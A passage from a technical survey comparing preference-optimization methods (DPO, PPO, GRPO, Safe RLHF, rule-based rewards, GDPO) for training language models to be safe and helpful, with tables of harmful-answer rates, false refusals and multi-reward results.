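| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
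| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model generates 16 answers and PPO's reward model is used to pick one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a method related to DPO that trains on individual answers labeled good or bad.

DPO was safer than PPO on two of the three test sets. The difference on DataAdvisor was only 4 prompts in 1,000. SFT did badly partly because its training data contained no safety examples.

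DPO still answered nearly all ordinary requests, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything. On three sets of such requests, it wrongly refused 1.4%, 2.2% and 0.4%, compared with 1.3%, 5.2% and 0.9% for PPO. The only clear difference was on the AlpacaEval prompts, where DPO wrongly refused about 18 and PPO about 42. This difference disappeared at a temperature of 0.1, where PPO's rate fell to 0.9%.

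PPO's figures also depend on how far the policy could move from the reference model. Janiak and colleagues kept the divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that. A different limit would have changed PPO's mix of harmful answers and false refusals, so the table compares only one setting of each method.

The safety pairs suited DPO well because each contained one safe and one unsafe answer. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, this kind of contrast kept refusal rates from falling sharply.

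Janiak and colleagues also trained Qwen2, but their appendix has no PPO run for it. DPO did much worse on Qwen2, answering 7.3%, 42.4% and 42.1% of the harmful prompts in the three sets, while KTO answered 1.7%, 16.9% and 15.8%. On LLaMA, DPO had beaten KTO on all three sets. The paper describes its trade-offs as consistent across the two models, but this reversal suggests that DPO's lead over PPO might not hold on another model either.

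### Long answers and constructive refusals

The same study measured two qualities on which DPO and PPO differed more. An answer counted as concise if the judge found it at least as concise as a reference answer. A refusal counted as constructive if it explained the danger or offered a safe alternative at least as well as the reference did. The table shows the share of answers that passed, again at a temperature of 1.0.

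| Quality and test set | SFT only | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, AlpacaFarm | 61% | 43% | 62% |
| Concise, AlpacaEval | 49% | 26% | 56% |
| Concise, Sequential Instructions | 58% | 30% | 55% |
| Constructive, PKU-SafeRLHF | 54% | 94% | 67% |
| Constructive, BeaverTails | 10% | 63% | 46% |
| Constructive, DataAdvisor | 1% | 75% | 33% |

DPO's long answers helped when it refused, because a good refusal needs more than a "no", but they were a drawback on ordinary requests. Outside the training distribution, DPO's answers to ordinary requests were more often factually sound than PPO's, at 66% against 59% on AlpacaEval and 85% against 75% on Sequential Instructions.

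Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO best balances concise answers with constructive refusals, but that depends on what a developer means by balance. Averaged over the test sets, DPO passed 33% of the time on concision and 77% on constructive refusals, while PPO passed 58% and 49%. If concision and constructive refusals are weighted equally, DPO has a slightly higher average, at 55% to PPO's 53%. PPO is the better choice for a developer who wants to avoid a very low pass rate on either.

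The concision scores are the least reliable in the study. Human annotators agreed with the judge on only 63.2% of them, compared with 98.4% for harmful answers, and the annotators were checking answers from other models. Random errors by the judge would tend to shrink the gap between DPO and PPO, but a consistent bias could either shrink the gap or create one. The paper's tables are also inconsistent at a temperature of 0.1, though not at 1.0. At 0.1, one table gives PPO a concision score of 64% on AlpacaFarm, and another implies 31%, which would make PPO wordier than DPO.

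The DPO loss may explain the long answers. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by the same small amount, a 200-token answer gains twice as much as a 100-token one. When labelers tend to prefer longer answers, as they did in the instruction data here, DPO can easily increase the margin by favoring length.

But labels that favor length can affect reinforcement learning too. Janiak and colleagues note that an earlier PPO model trained on the instruction data alone strongly tended to give long answers, while theirs, which also learned from safety pairs, did not.

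*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports a case where the reward directly made answers longer. Its method, PARED, trains a small classifier to tell expert answers from the policy's own, then rewards the policy for answers the classifier rates as expert-like. The classifier used eight features of each answer, including length, and learned to associate longer answers with experts. The policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the classifier stayed fixed, but the average ended at 648 when the classifier was repeatedly retrained on the policy's latest answers.

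DPO doesn't always produce overly long answers either. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and several variants. Their own variant averaged 1,879 tokens on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as DPO, and they did not consider this too verbose. A developer who cares about length should therefore check whether the preferred answers in the dataset are longer than the rejected ones before attributing long outputs to the algorithm.

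### An older comparison with safety ranked first

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on data with a true preference hierarchy, where helpfulness decided a pair only when both answers were safe. They trained Llama 2 7B and scored its answers with two models released alongside the SafeRLHF dataset, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the same release, so zero means as helpful as Beaver.

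| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, with both-unsafe pairs removed | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, with both-safe pairs removed | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Four rounds of DPO on new answers | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

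PPO was far better than plain DPO on both goals. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and the ones the starting model would write. Extra SFT reduced that mismatch, and DPO improved on both goals.

Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe also had a large effect, making the DPO model safer and more helpful. Such pairs teach the model to prefer one harmful answer to another, so it isn't surprising that they do little for safety.

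The paper's main results table understates how well DPO can do on helpfulness. Its DPO figures for Llama 2, −2.86 for helpfulness and 95.8% for safety, are identical to those of the run that removed pairs in which both responses were safe. Helpfulness decides the preference only in those pairs, so this DPO model had no helpfulness labels to learn from. A fairer comparison uses the DPO run that kept those pairs and the PPO run with the same extra SFT. PPO still scores higher on both goals, with 4.47 against 2.46 on helpfulness and 99.6% against 80.8% on safety.

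Running DPO on new answers, labeled in each round by a learned reward model, closed the safety gap. The share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after one round to 99.7% after two. Helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout, far below PPO's. Needing a reward model also makes DPO less simple.

Xu and colleagues found a smaller difference between PPO and DPO on the pooled labels of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO won 36% of comparisons against DPO trained on fresh answers and lost 28%.

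The more recent *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) questions whether fresh answers are always better. It divides training into stages with different data requirements and proposes a way to identify the boundaries between them.

### One goal where DPO failed

Xu and colleagues found the largest gap between DPO and PPO on a task with a single goal. They trained a 34-billion-parameter code model to solve programming problems from CodeContests, where a program succeeds if it passes the tests. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them.

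| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored programs | 0.0% |
| DPO on new programs | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass over the data, DPO produced meaningless snippets of code. PPO used the test results as its reward rather than a learned reward model. The new programs for DPO were also labeled using the tests, so DPO's poor result can't be due to bad labels.

This counts against the simple form of the rule of thumb, because passing tests is a clear single goal. It fits better with OpenAI's guidance, which recommends reinforcement learning when a grader can measure success.

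PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. On APPS, another set of programming problems, a basic version with small batches solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Three changes, including much larger batches, raised PPO's score to 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, the same changes raised the average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. Someone who tries PPO without this tuning could easily conclude that DPO is better.

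### How much the algorithm matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of the algorithm, the data, the reward model and the training prompts. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. To compare the algorithms, they used the same labeled pairs from each of five datasets to train the DPO model and PPO's reward model.

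| Dataset | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

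Ivison and colleagues also report a 2.3-point advantage for PPO on safety, but it depends on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on pairs of answers. Without that dataset, PPO was 0.2 points worse. The SFT model scored 91.8 on safety before preference training. Training on the Arena data lowered that score with both methods, but less with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. If so, the result reflects how strongly each method followed bad labels more than which is better at learning to be safe.

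The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Better reward models helped little. Moving from a 13-billion-parameter to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, both trained on UltraFeedback, raised the policy's overall average by 0.6 points. Most of that gain came from mathematics, where accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it got slightly worse.

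They also tried prompts with more mathematics and code, because PPO can train on prompts that have no labels. This didn't improve the Tülu 2 model overall. With a newer Llama 3 model and the large reward model, the change lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. So PPO can fail in more ways than DPO, even with a stronger reward model.

Later studies support the emphasis on data but differ on which part matters. Ivison and colleagues thought that choosing the right winner in each pair mattered more than the quality of the answers, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred answers mattered most to DPO's performance. According to that paper, making the two answers in a pair more different helps mostly because it improves the preferred one. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a smaller mixture selected with reward scores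 outperformed larger individual datasets.

These findings are about general chat quality. Rejected answers can matter more when the goal is to stop a particular behavior. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' toxicity experiments, for example, SFT on only the preferred texts didn't reduce toxicity.

### The effect of the starting model

Wiliński and colleagues ran a newer comparison on two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, using prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 expert answers, half for adults and half for children. DPO trained the small models to prefer these answers to ones Qwen had written. In the alternative, called direct reward, a larger Gemma model scored each new answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GRPO trained the small models to increase the average of the two scores.

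Each method was run both from the original model and from a version already trained with SFT on the expert answers. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each resulting model with the original. The table gives the win rates, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
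| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After SFT, DPO was ahead on Qwen and the direct reward was ahead on Gemma. Testing only Qwen could have led a developer to the opposite conclusion from testing only Gemma.

DPO's result on Qwen also rose by 35 points when training started from the SFT version. Most of that gain came from SFT, which alone reached 79.0%. Adding DPO after SFT raised the result by 3 points on Qwen and 4 on Gemma. The direct reward lowered the SFT result by 5 points on Qwen and raised it by 26 on Gemma.

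DPO may have had little chance to change the original models. It ran for 250 steps with a β of 0.5, while training with the direct reward ran for 1,250 steps at five times the learning rate. On Gemma, 507 of the 800 comparisons between DPO and the original model were ties, which suggests that the answers had hardly improved or worsened. Gemma's DPO run also used rejected answers written by Qwen, so it learned to avoid another model's mistakes.

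The two methods also learned from different information. DPO trained on answers from GPT-5.1, while the direct reward used only scores from a different model. PARED is a closer comparison because its reward comes from the same expert answers that DPO used. It beat DPO from both starting points on both models, with 85.8% against 82.0% on Qwen after SFT and 61.8% against 54.2% on Gemma. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both of those cases, and PARED is the paper's own method, so its designers probably gave it more attention. The paper didn't compare any of these methods head to head.

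### How far both methods fall short of the best policy

In theory, DPO and RLHF aim for the same best policy. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated how much reward that policy would earn and checked how close each method came.

The calculation starts from DPO's formula for an answer's score, which is β times the log-ratio plus a term for the prompt. Average the scores of the best policy's answers, then subtract the average for the reference model's answers. The prompt's term cancels, leaving

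$$\text{gain} = \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, one scoring 1 and the other 0, and β is 1. The best policy writes the better answer 73.1% of the time, so the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The KL divergences between the best policy and the reference model, one in each direction, are 0.111 and 0.120, which add up to the 0.231 gain in average score.

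Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate this limit from the reference model's own answers before any training. They compared the estimate with results on a safety task and a summarization task. PPO, GRPO and DPO all earned much less reward than the limit allows for the distance they moved from the reference model. Best-of-N sampling came close to the limit.

When PPO beats DPO in an experiment, or the reverse, both methods still miss their target by a wide margin, and better tuning of either could change the order.

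This result is consistent with the study by Janiak and colleagues, in which best-of-16 sampling still answered 74% of the DataAdvisor prompts. Picking the best of 16 answers can create a divergence of at most $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8, while their PPO policy could diverge by up to 6. Best-of-N improves answers efficiently within a small divergence, but it can't produce a safe answer if the original model never writes one.

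Reinforcement learning can run into the same difficulty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models with a reward that recorded only whether an answer was safe. Because GRPO scores answers relative to their group, it learns nothing when all of them are unsafe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$ and each group has $G$ answers, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

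$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

A group of eight responses has a 34% chance of including at least one safe response when the model is safe 5% of the time, but only an 8% chance when it is safe 1% of the time. GRPO therefore learns least on the prompts where the model is most often unsafe. In an early run, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses.

The results varied widely between models. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 38.2% to 32.6% on the HarmBench test, and the rate rose from 8.3% to 32.0% on another test, StrongREJECT. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO cut the HarmBench rate from 52.3% to 18.8%, but unnecessary refusals rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.

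DPO doesn't depend on the policy finding a safe answer by chance, because a stored pair can already contain one. Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy gains the same advantage by also training the model to imitate safe reference answers, and it uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. With both changes, the distilled model's rate of unnecessary refusals returned to 0.4%, and its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench was 20.9%. Their results don't include DPO, so they show a weakness of plain GRPO but don't establish that DPO would do better on these models.

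### Several goals in one signal

Janiak et al., Xu et al. and Ivison et al. each trained PPO on a single reward and DPO on a single set of labels. A win for PPO in these studies is therefore not evidence that conflicting goals need several reward models.

In the hierarchy experiment, PPO did well on both goals with a single reward model trained on labels that already put safety first. PPO used the hierarchy better than DPO did, which supports the rule of preferring RLHF in such cases. But PPO's advantage was just as clear on code, which had only one goal, so the hierarchy may not be the reason for it.

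How often the goals conflicted also matters. In the data that Janiak and colleagues used, the safety labels were for PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and the other labels were for ordinary instructions. A model can learn to be careful with one kind of prompt and helpful with the other without weighing two opposing labels for the same pair of answers. This makes the mixture an easy case for pooled labels. Good results from DPO on it don't show that DPO could handle a dataset in which half the annotators preferred working instructions for opening a neighbor's lock and the other half didn't.

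The direct reward of Wiliński and colleagues scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then averaged the two scores. DPO had no such scores in that experiment, so the comparison changed both the algorithm and the training signal. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train DPO and PPO twice each, once on pooled labels and once on separate signals for the same answers.

Ivison and colleagues ran part of such a test on UltraFeedback, which has an overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. DPO averaged 60.3 when the preference labels were based on the overall scores and 61.0 when they were based on the average of the separate scores. This 0.7-point gain is as large as the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO.

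## Experiments with a separate reward model for each goal

Ivison and colleagues averaged separate quality scores before training, so DPO still received one preference label for each pair. A developer can instead keep the scores separate until policy training begins. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

### How Safe RLHF works

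As in PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe and compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety marks here are based on 14 categories of harm. An ordinary reward model, $R$, is trained on the helpfulness comparisons.

The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Comparisons alone determine only the differences between scores, so they can't show where harm begins. Dai and colleagues therefore add the safe-or-unsafe marks to the loss. Let $y_h$ be the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_s$ the less harmful one, and let $m$ be +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The loss is

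$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(m_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(m_s\,C(y_s)\big).$$

The last two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and the scores of safe answers below it. When Dai and colleagues left these terms out, the scores agreed with the safety marks only 55.4% of the time, which is too low to base a limit on the scores.

Ideally, every answer the policy writes would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues began with that requirement, but reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce it. They replaced it with a limit on the average:

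$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0.$$

The setting $d$ makes the limit stricter. With $d = 3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower. The conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024) describe $d$ as a way to overshoot the constraint.

Training then maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$, along with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The weight λ changes as training goes on:

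$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big),$$

where α sets the size of the change. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and $d$ was 3. Suppose the average cost of recent answers is −1, which is 2 above the limit. Then

$$\ln \lambda = 0 + 0.04 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.08, \qquad \lambda = 1.083.$$

The policy update divides both terms by $1 + \lambda$, so the share of the weight on harm rises from 50% to 52%. Suppose the policy then becomes much safer and the average cost drops to −5, which is 2 below the limit. The next update gives

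$$\ln \lambda = 0.08 - 0.04 \times 1.083 \times 2 = -0.007, \qquad \lambda = 0.993.$$

Harm now counts slightly less than it did at the start, and training can put more effort into helpfulness.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. In each round, the latest model wrote three to six answers per prompt, annotators labeled them, and the researchers used the labels to train new reward and cost models for the next run of PPO. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers.

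| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Labeled pairs with two unsafe answers | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Reward model: accuracy on comparisons | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model: accuracy on comparisons | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model: accuracy on safety marks | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

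The pairs in each column came from the model before that round, so the fourth row shows how quickly harmful answers became rare. The first round moved the policy's answers toward lower cost, and the second reduced harmful content further. In the third round, the answers became more helpful while most of them stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues credit the adjustable weight, which let training favor helpfulness because the model was already safe enough.

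On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% for Alpaca-7B to 2.5% after round 3. Human evaluators also compared the models' answers, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means evaluators would prefer its answers in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

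These gains came from new labels, new prompts and repeated training as well as from separate scores. Two comparisons within the first round better isolate the effect of separate scores.

In one experiment, annotators gave a single overall verdict on each pair of the same answers, and a model was trained on those verdicts with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on the overall verdict, compared with 69.0% when judging helpfulness separately and 66.5% when judging safety separately. Some of the benefit of separate signals may therefore come from asking people clearer questions, and DPO could use those cleaner labels too.

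The other comparison kept both models but fixed the weight on harm at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, the right fixed weight leads to the same best policy as a limit on harm, so Safe RLHF's advantage must come from finding a good weight automatically or from changing it during training. The gaps between the fixed weights were wide, so a value such as 1.5 or 3 might have done better than any of the seven.

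### Why a limit on average harm is weaker than strict priority

As in the lock example, a policy can meet a limit on average harm and still write some harmful answers. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, which meets the limit used in rounds 2 and 3. Strict priority does not let harmless answers offset a harmful one in this way.

The limit also applies to the cost model's estimates rather than to actual harm. In rounds 2 and 3, the cost model gave about 15% of test answers a cost with the wrong sign, so even a limit on every answer would let some harmful ones through.

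*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods. HC-RLHF replaces the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many safe answers to offset a few very harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces Dai and colleagues' adjustable penalty with a fixed one. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a DPO-based method to pursue the same kind of limit.

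### Merging separately trained models

A weighted sum commits the developer to one trade-off per training run. To compare weights in steps of 0.1, a developer would have to train 11 policies for two goals and 66 for three. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training just one policy for each reward and then averaging the finished networks, parameter by parameter. For two goals,

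$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies and λ is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Three goals need three training runs, and the developer can change the mixture afterward without any more training.

Averaging the parameters could easily have produced a useless network, because a network's output isn't a simple function of its parameters. The method depends on the merged model scoring at least as high on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores. If one policy scores 8 on helpfulness and 2 on concision and the other scores 4 and 6, an even merge should score at least 6 on helpfulness and 4 on concision. Rame and colleagues attribute the method's success to both policies starting from the same pretrained network and staying close to it during fine-tuning. The condition fails for networks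 trained from scratch.

Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B and PPO for their main language experiments. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. As the merging weight λ moved from 0 to 1, the merged models traced a curve of trade-offs that was better than the straight line between the two specialists. Rame and colleagues compared this curve with the one from separate weighted-sum runs, using a measure on which lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the weighted sums, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. Merging roughly matched the weighted sums with far fewer training runs.

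The tests were fairly easy. In the chat-assistant experiments, every reward model rated whether an answer was adequate, so the goals were unlikely to conflict much. The same reward models supplied the final scores, so the results wouldn't reveal a policy that had learned to exploit them. Mixing weights still set a compromise between goals, so merging doesn't give safety strict priority. Merging needs only finished networks with a common origin, so a developer could also try it with policies trained by DPO.

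### Scoring explicit rules one by one

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adds a safety signal in a different way. It breaks the desired behavior into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticizes the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.

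The right combination depends on the request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal without a lecture, and someone who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a more empathetic reply. The model should answer a request to classify a hateful message, because the user isn't asking for new hateful content.

The total reward adds these estimates to the score from a helpfulness reward model:

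$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is one of the estimates and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated answers whose correct ranking they knew, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, the weights minimize

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big).$$

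Suppose the helpfulness model gives a detailed answer to a criminal request 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point. Before the rules add anything, the loss is $1 + 3 - 1 = 3$. If the fitted weights add 2 points to the refusal and subtract 1 from the detailed answer, the refusal has 3 points and the detailed answer has 2, and the loss falls to zero. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

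This comes closer to strict priority than Safe RLHF's limit does, because the loss penalizes the wrong order within every pair and doesn't let results on one prompt make up for those on another. It doesn't guarantee the right order for new answers, though. The total score is still a sum, so an unsafe answer with an unusually high helpfulness score could rank above a safe one.

Mu and colleagues compared three PPO policies roughly the size of GPT-4. The first used only a helpfulness reward model, the second used a single reward model trained on both helpfulness labels and human safety labels, and the third combined the helpfulness reward model with the rules.

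| Safety signal | No unsafe content | Safe requests answered | No unsafe content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Researchers from the team judged the answers for the first two columns without knowing which model wrote them. For the last column, an automated grader scored answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Training with the rules made the answers slightly less safe than training with the human labels, but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals.

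This comparison both moved safety into a separate signal and replaced human ratings with explicit rules and an AI grader. Mu and colleagues changed less in a further experiment on a smaller policy. They kept the reward model trained on human safety labels and added the rules to it, which reduced unnecessary refusals by about 16 percentage points. An extra signal can therefore correct a reward model that has learned the wrong balance.

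The method needs a capable grader. OpenAI's largest model judged the individual statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%. Rules also suit behavior that people can describe precisely. Mu and colleagues expect them to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging a good essay, where a reward model trained on human preferences can cover what the rules miss.

### What GRPO loses when it adds rewards first

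Developers who use GRPO often add up each answer's rewards for all their goals. GRPO then subtracts the average total for the group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an answer that passes two pass-or-fail tests can get the same advantage, and so the same encouragement, as an answer that passes only one. Suppose there are two answers, one that fails both tests and one that passes a single test, for totals of 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the better answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are again −0.707 and +0.707.

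Some of this loss would also occur with a single reward, because dividing by the spread treats scores of 0 and 1 like scores of 0 and 2. The loss specific to multiple goals comes from adding the rewards together. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum when the rest of the group stays the same. GRPO can therefore treat a correct answer that is too long the same as a wrong answer of the right length.

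*AeSlides* (2026), which trains models to design slides, points out that when rewards are on different scales, the one with the largest spread mostly determines the total. If helpfulness scores vary by 10 points within a group and harm scores by 1, the harm scores will have little effect on GRPO training unless the developer rescales the rewards.

### GDPO: normalizing each reward separately

NVIDIA's GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) is a version of GRPO, not DPO. It normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results. In the example above, an answer that passes both tests gets 0.707 for each, or 1.414 in total, while an answer that passes one test still gets 0.707. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

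A group of four answers shows how this changes the balance between goals. The advantages below leave out the final rescaling.

| Answer | Correct? | Short enough? | Total reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats the first three answers alike. GDPO favors answer A because only one answer in the group is correct, while two are short enough. GDPO gives more weight to rarer successes, which helps when the rare success is the one the developer cares about. If two answers had been correct and only one had been short enough, GDPO would have favored the short one.

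GDPO can't recover every lost distinction. Suppose two of three answers are correct but too long, and the third is wrong but short enough. Each answer passes exactly one test, so the two normalized rewards are opposites and, with equal weights, cancel for all three answers. GDPO therefore gives no signal in this case, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does.

Their experiments still favored GDPO overall. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. The table gives averages over five runs.

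| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The third row shows the results of a simpler fix, removing the division. Totals of 0 and 2 then produce a stronger signal than totals of 0 and 1, but the model never learned the format.

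On mathematics problems, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 53.1% of the AIME competition problems after training with GDPO, compared with 50.2% after GRPO. It exceeded the length limit in 0.2% of answers after GDPO and 2.1% after GRPO. But on Olympiad Bench, another set of competition problems, the same model was slightly more accurate after GRPO, with 60.2% correct compared with 59.7% after GDPO.

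When training on code with three rewards, GDPO's gains were mostly on the secondary goals. On CodeContests, programs from both methods passed 65.6% of the tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers (15.8% versus 19.3%) and fewer programs with errors (2.5% versus 3.9%).

Several other papers propose related fixes. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) also normalizes the rewards individually before adding them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) argues that averages measured during training shift too much early on, so it measures each reward's average and spread once and keeps them fixed. *SAW* (2026) changes the reward weights according to the stage of training, because some rewards stop improving earlier than others. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to design molecules, confirms that the final rescaling matters for stable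 training.

### Giving one reward priority over another

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a developer can set priorities by changing the weights. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of overlong answers barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and changed clearly only at 0.25. Staying under a length limit is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the policy learned to do it almost regardless of the weight.

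A conditional reward, which gives an answer the length reward only if the answer is also correct, worked better. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
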